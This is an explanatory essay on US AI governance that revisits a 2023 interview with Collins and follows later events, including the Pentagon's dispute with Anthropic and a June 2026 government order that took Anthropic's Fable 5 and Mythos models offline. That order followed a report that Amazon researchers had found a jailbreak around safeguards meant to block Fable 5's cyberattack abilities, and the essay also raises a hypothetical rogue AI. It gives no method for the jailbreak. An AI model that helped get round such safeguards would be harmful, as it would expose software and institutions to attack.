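NIST divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which patients a doctor should see first. The hospital governs by deciding who is responsible for the system and who can stop it. It maps by working out where staff will use the software and whom a mistake could hurt. It measures by testing how often the software is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some patients than for others. It manages by deciding whether to fix, restrict or abandon the software, and by monitoring it afterwards. NIST does not say how many errors are too many, so a hospital could follow every step and still accept a risk that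 its patients would not.

Even so, Collins said, many companies found the framework very helpful. Before it existed, someone handling compliance at a mid-sized company who searched for guidance would find "like 1,000 different papers about AI ethics", some about users' responsibilities and some about the paperclip thought experiment. The framework saved that person work by providing a list from a recognised body, and it let them tell their boss that the company had checked every box.

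Collins wanted users to be able to know that an AI system had passed safety tests without understanding how it worked, as drivers can with cars. He thought AI systems could carry the equivalent of nutritional labels. The government might set the standard, or an independent body might, as long as the industry didn't capture it. Wiblin suggested starting with voluntary testing and adding legal requirements once people knew what to require. Collins had no strong view on the order and thought it might be right to begin with binding rules.

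Legislators in Colorado and Texas kept the framework optional but gave companies a legal reason to follow it. Under Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, a company that followed the framework, and that found and corrected its own violation, would have a defence in court. Colorado postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 offers a similar defence, based on NIST's companion guide for generative AI.

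The weakness of this arrangement is that a president can change what state law rewards by having NIST rewrite its guidance, since both legislatures referred to the latest version. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The original framework recommends that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risk. A future administration could restore such language just as easily, and companies that built their procedures on the framework would have to change them to match.

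### Why skilled immigration stalled

Collins knew almost nothing about immigration before he joined OSTP, where he worked on a few issues related to it. He came to see the United States' appeal to foreigners as a "latent superpower" that it wasn't using. He also thought that the countries people leave often benefit, because emigrants send back money and knowledge and keep working with colleagues at home. He did see one AI safety objection, that more foreign researchers might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

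Collins thought both parties wanted to admit more skilled workers, but that reform had stalled because each demanded something in return. Democrats would agree only if the country also admitted more asylum seekers, and Republicans only in exchange for something like a border wall.

If this is right, we would expect politicians to object mostly to the terms of a deal. If they object to skilled immigration itself, there was less agreement than Collins believed.

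While Collins was at OSTP, Congress came close to exempting foreigners with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from the annual limits on green cards, which give permanent residence. These limits matter a great deal to Indian researchers, who can wait decades because no country's citizens may receive more than a small share of the cards. The House included the exemption in the America COMPETES Act, a large bill on competition with China that it passed in February 2022. The Senate's version had no such exemption. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed putting immigration into the bill, and negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed that August.

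This fits Collins's account fairly well. The subsidies for chip factories passed with votes from both parties, while the exemption for the people who might work in them was dropped in negotiations. But only one House Republican had voted for the original bill. Since it ran to thousands of pages, the vote doesn't show whether the others supported the exemption.

The H-1B visa is a harder case for Collins. It lets American employers hire foreign professionals for a limited time, and many AI researchers have worked on one. In September 2025 Trump required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker coming from abroad. In his proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that outsourcing companies were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff, and cited a study that found a 36% discount for entry-level H-1B positions.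 He also called abuse of the programme a national security threat, partly because it discouraged Americans from scientific careers. A year earlier, Biden had cited national security as a reason to bring in foreign AI experts faster.

Trump objected to much of the programme itself, rather than holding back a policy he liked to win a concession. But he also wrote that companies should still be able to hire the "best of the best", told the Department of Homeland Security to favour highly paid applicants, and let it waive the $100,000 payment in the national interest. A leading AI company might well pay that much for a researcher it badly wanted, but a small company or a rural hospital would find that much harder.

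The courts have disagreed about whether he could impose the payment:

- In December 2025 a federal judge upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, as Mekelburg (2025), in *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*, reported.
- In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states and voided the policy, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He found that the payment was a tax, the law firm Ogletree Deakins explained.
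- In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).
- On 18 September Trump extended the requirement for another year anyway. Twelve days later a judge in California also blocked its enforcement, finding among other things that the agencies had skipped the required public comment period.

The payment was therefore not in effect at the end of September 2026, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents plaintiffs in the California case. Those plaintiffs include nurses' employers, churches, schools and the United Auto Workers, so the alliance extends beyond the technology industry.

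*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reported that when Trump renewed the payment, he also added restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) had proposed a separate fee of $103,265, this time through the ordinary rulemaking process. Employers would pay it for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit, including petitions for people with advanced degrees from American universities. That is hard to reconcile with welcoming the best of the best, since many of the people Collins wanted to attract would have such a degree.

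The parties agreed on some things, but on fewer than Collins thought. Politicians in both readily praise brilliant foreign scientists. They agree much less about ordinary programmers on temporary visas, and immigration law has to distinguish between the two groups. Bargaining may explain why Congress didn't act in 2022, but not why a president tried to make the main visa for skilled workers far more expensive. Collins had cautioned that he was not an expert on immigration.

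### OpenAI's promise

Companies can act without waiting for Congress, and in July 2023 OpenAI seemed to be doing so. It promised 20% of its computing power to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the alignment problem within four years. Collins called the promise a very good sign. He knew Leike well, thought highly of his work, and had no reason to doubt that OpenAI meant it.

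Collins thought a commitment was better than none, but that its value would depend on what the companies did. Companies feel a tension between good publicity and profit, and many had made pledges that sounded great but turned out to be "much more complicated". He also thought an outside audit might conclude that more of the money should go to nearer-term risks.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Because OpenAI kept buying more, the team's share of the total would shrink even if the company kept the promise in full. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule and named nobody outside the company to check that it was keeping the promise.

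Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20% of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Collins's trust in Leike seems to have been justified, but Leike didn't control how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

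## Who in government can act when an AI system is dangerous

In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked Collins who would have the authority to go into AI laboratories and lock the software down in an emergency. He asked Collins to imagine that an AI system had gone rogue on a modest scale, or that somebody had used one to kill a lot of people, and that everyone agreed the government had to step in.

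Collins had not worked on this question and based his answer on a few public legal analyses. He said that officials had powers to respond, but that these were "totally fragmented" because nobody had designed them with AI in mind. Who took charge would depend on the type of incident, which might be a cybersecurity problem or physical harm caused by a laboratory's system. Physical harm could fall to anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard. He was fairly optimistic that somebody could do something, but expected a good deal of confusion at first about which powers to use and how to coordinate.

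Wiblin pointed out that a laboratory that wanted the government's help would be much easier to deal with, because officials wouldn't need the legal power to force it to cooperate. In testimony to Congress, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a new federal agency for AI. Collins said it remained to be seen whether that would happen, and there is still no such agency.

### What the Defense Production Act can do

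Collins first thought of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He called this "not quite nationalisation". His examples were the car manufacturers that made military equipment in the Second World War, before the Act existed, and the companies that Trump told to make ventilators during the pandemic. Collins had read a paper that concluded the president probably couldn't use the Act to make AI companies do certain research or stop doing it. Wiblin wondered whether the government could order a laboratory's whole staff to play solitaire all day, which Collins thought would be a question for the Supreme Court.

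The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains the Act's main powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government can require a company to fill government orders first, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities, as it did when it rationed metals during the Korean War. Officials have barely used the allocation power since then, so its limits are unclear. A separate part of the Act lets the government collect information from industry.

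Congress wrote the Act mainly to help the government get things it needs, so it is not well suited to shutting something down. The allocation power comes closest, because a president might argue that it covers who may use an AI service, though that would be a bold reading of a little-used power.

### Biden's reporting order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 18 days after the interview came out. He used the Act's power to collect information to require developers of certain powerful models to report on their training, their model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The law firm Covington (2023) expected most AI systems to fall outside these rules, which covered only models that posed a "serious risk" to security and met certain technical criteria.

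An official who read an alarming report could not use the reporting rules to block the model. Biden asked for advice on stronger measures. In the order, he told the secretary of homeland security to recommend ways to regulate models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, 2023). He also ordered the work that led to NSM-25.

Even the reporting rules were controversial. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, objected that the order drew on a national defence law but was driven partly by concerns about discrimination and job losses. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans called the rules overreach. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

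### The Pentagon's threat and the supply-chain designation

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Act's stronger powers to expand the military's use of an AI system, rather than to restrict one. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Friday deadline to agree. Officials warned that they might otherwise invoke the Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

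Rozenshtein thought the legality of the Pentagon's demand would depend on what it asked for. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, the government could reasonably argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude would look much more like ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. This supports Collins's doubt about using the Act to direct research. Rozenshtein added that Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

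Anthropic did not give in, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The military had to stop using its models, and defence contractors could not use them on Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government had never done this to an American company before. Rozenshtein found the designation hard to reconcile with the other threat, since the Pentagon was calling Anthropic's technology both a supply-chain danger and so essential that the government had to compel access to it.

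In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

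Even if the designation survives, it would be of little use in Wiblin's emergency because it restricts only what the military and its contractors may use.

### How two models disappeared

The closest thing so far to the lockdown Wiblin described involved Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 with safeguards to block those abilities. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards.

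Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan reported that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June, at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A letter from Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Amodei called Lutnick back when he realised the letter would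 lead to this shutdown, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

The Commerce Department often sends "is informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular customers, such as a Chinese buyer of chip-making equipment. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

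Mayer Brown, a law firm, said the use of these powers was new in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Although the second rule concerns specific countries, the letter covered every foreigner.

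### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had good reason to worry about a way around Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown had legal doubts but agreed that the fear had some factual basis in the public record. Security officials had also lost some trust in the company after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

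Officials said they had acted reluctantly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, and Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, Fortune (2026) reported. Senior officials had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting. But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning that the government saw Fable as a security threat, and then got a 90-minute deadline.

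Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point about other models in an open letter.

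Critics outside the company mostly objected to how the government acted. Dean Ball, the former OSTP adviser, couldn't tell whether the action was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop British people from using American models. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

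The technical dispute is hard to settle from public evidence because the government has not published its tests. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. But if other models could do the same thing, withdrawing only Anthropic's would have achieved little. The objection to the procedure is stronger, because a company can't follow a standard that nobody has told it about.

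### How much confusion there was

Collins was right that officials would find a power they could use, and they found it in about a day. They avoided some of the confusion he expected by skipping the usual consultation. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

The confusion came afterwards, when officials had to decide what would make the models safe enough to return. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes. The Treasury, OSTP and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also joined the technical talks. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

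On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored?" Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), shows that six days after the shutdown, even members of Congress did not know who was in charge.

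Collins had expected the type of incident to determine who responded. This was a cybersecurity problem, but the warning went to the Treasury and the order came from Commerce. Jassy's contacts and Lutnick's legal powers mattered more than job titles, which fits Collins's remark that people can learn little from an organisation chart.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and the models returned on 1 July. According to a Lutnick statement quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

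The episode was an easier test than the one Wiblin had in mind, because there was no disaster and Anthropic obeyed within hours. The letter restricted access by foreigners but did not forbid the company's American staff to run the models or train better ones, so it would have been a poor way to contain a system that was dangerous inside the laboratory.

### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to deal with such problems in advance. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and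 can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

Officials had 60 days to work out the details of the framework. They reportedly finished in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and depends on developers' cooperation, so it was never likely to help with advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

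American developers may find it hard to decline. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, fears that a president could secretly favour companies he likes or give his own party early access to new models.

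It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Kessler expected more rules on releases, but he told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An improvised order is quicker than a new law and easier to adapt to an unfamiliar threat, but it leaves other companies unsure what would get their models withdrawn.

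### The bargain Collins proposed in 2025

Seven months before the shutdown, Collins and Ben Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* for much closer ties between AI companies and the government (Buchanan and Collins 2025, *The AI Grand Bargain*). Buchanan had been Biden's special adviser on AI and now advises companies including Anthropic.

They thought the American approach of leaving AI to private companies had worked well because investors could see the profits and were willing to pay for the computing. But money could not solve every problem:

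- **Electricity.** Anthropic estimated that AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies can pay for power plants, but they need permits and connections to the grid.
- **People.** About 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, according to a Georgetown study, and the companies do not control visas.
- **Spies.** Foreign intelligence services want to steal model weights and the tricks that let companies train models with less computing power. The government knows things about these services that companies do not.

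China produced more than twice as much electricity as the United States and had tied its AI companies closely to its security agencies, though it still lacked advanced chips. Buchanan and Collins feared that China would overtake the United States if Washington did not help.

Under the proposed bargain, the government would speed up energy projects, admit more foreign experts, warn companies about hacking attempts and help them vet staff. In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, explain the technology to officials and meet strict security standards if they did national security work. They would also give CAISI more time and resources to test new models. Both sides would then be better prepared to make difficult decisions quickly, such as whether to accept slower innovation if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

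Collins made some of these points in the 2023 interview, when he wanted laboratories and officials to talk more and the country to admit more skilled workers. By 2025 he wanted laboratories and officials to depend on each other. He also wrote about China with less nuance than before, in an essay subtitled "What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race". He may have changed his mind after two years at the NSC, or he may have been following his own advice on how to get policymakers' attention. Apart from a brief mention of civil society, the essay has almost nothing on the public consultation he cared so much about in 2023.

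The essay does not say who should act in an emergency. Its proposals would give officials better information and people to call, which would help with the kind of confusion seen in June. But Anthropic already had close contacts with the government. The company says US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Anthropic and the government still ended up arguing about a jailbreak three days after it.

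The Center for American Progress's objection to Trump's framework also applies to the bargain in the essay. A company that relies on the government for power, visas and security has more to lose by refusing an improper request. Buchanan and Collins wrote that strict protections against surveillance and other abuses were essential to earning developers' trust. Within months, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic for insisting on such limits.

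Like Sullivan, they pointed to the railways. In nineteenth-century America, private companies planned and built most of the lines, and the government set safety rules for things like air brakes. The comparison supports a stronger policy than they recommend, because those rules were mandatory, while the tests they want CAISI to run would be voluntary.
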